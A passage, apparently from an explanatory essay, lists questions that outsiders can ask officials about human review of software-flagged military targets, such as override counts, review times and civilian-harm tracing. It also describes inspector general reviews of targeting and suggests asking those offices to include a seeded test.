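- What are the minimum time per flag and the maximum load, and how often did units exceed the load?
- How does the rejection rate on the busiest days compare with the rate on the quietest?
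- How many nominations did reviewers refuse, and how many of those refusals did a senior officer override?
- Does the target record show whether a nomination began with a software flag, and how long does the military keep it?
- How many unflagged items did anyone check, and how many reports of civilian harm led investigators back to a particular approval?

An official can answer most of these questions with a number, and "we don't collect that" is also a useful answer. A refusal is harder to interpret, because officials may keep good results secret as well as bad ones. In that case, the outsider can ask whether an inspector general or a congressional committee has seen the figures.

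These bodies examine targeting, but often in secret. In February 2026 the inspector general issued a classified report with two recommendations on targeting terminology and practices, according to the public record of DoD OIG's *Management Advisory*. In May the office announced an evaluation of how Southern Command selects its targets (DoD OIG (2026)). A journalist, a legislator's aide or a supplier's employee can write to such an office while the work is under way and ask it to include a seeded test.
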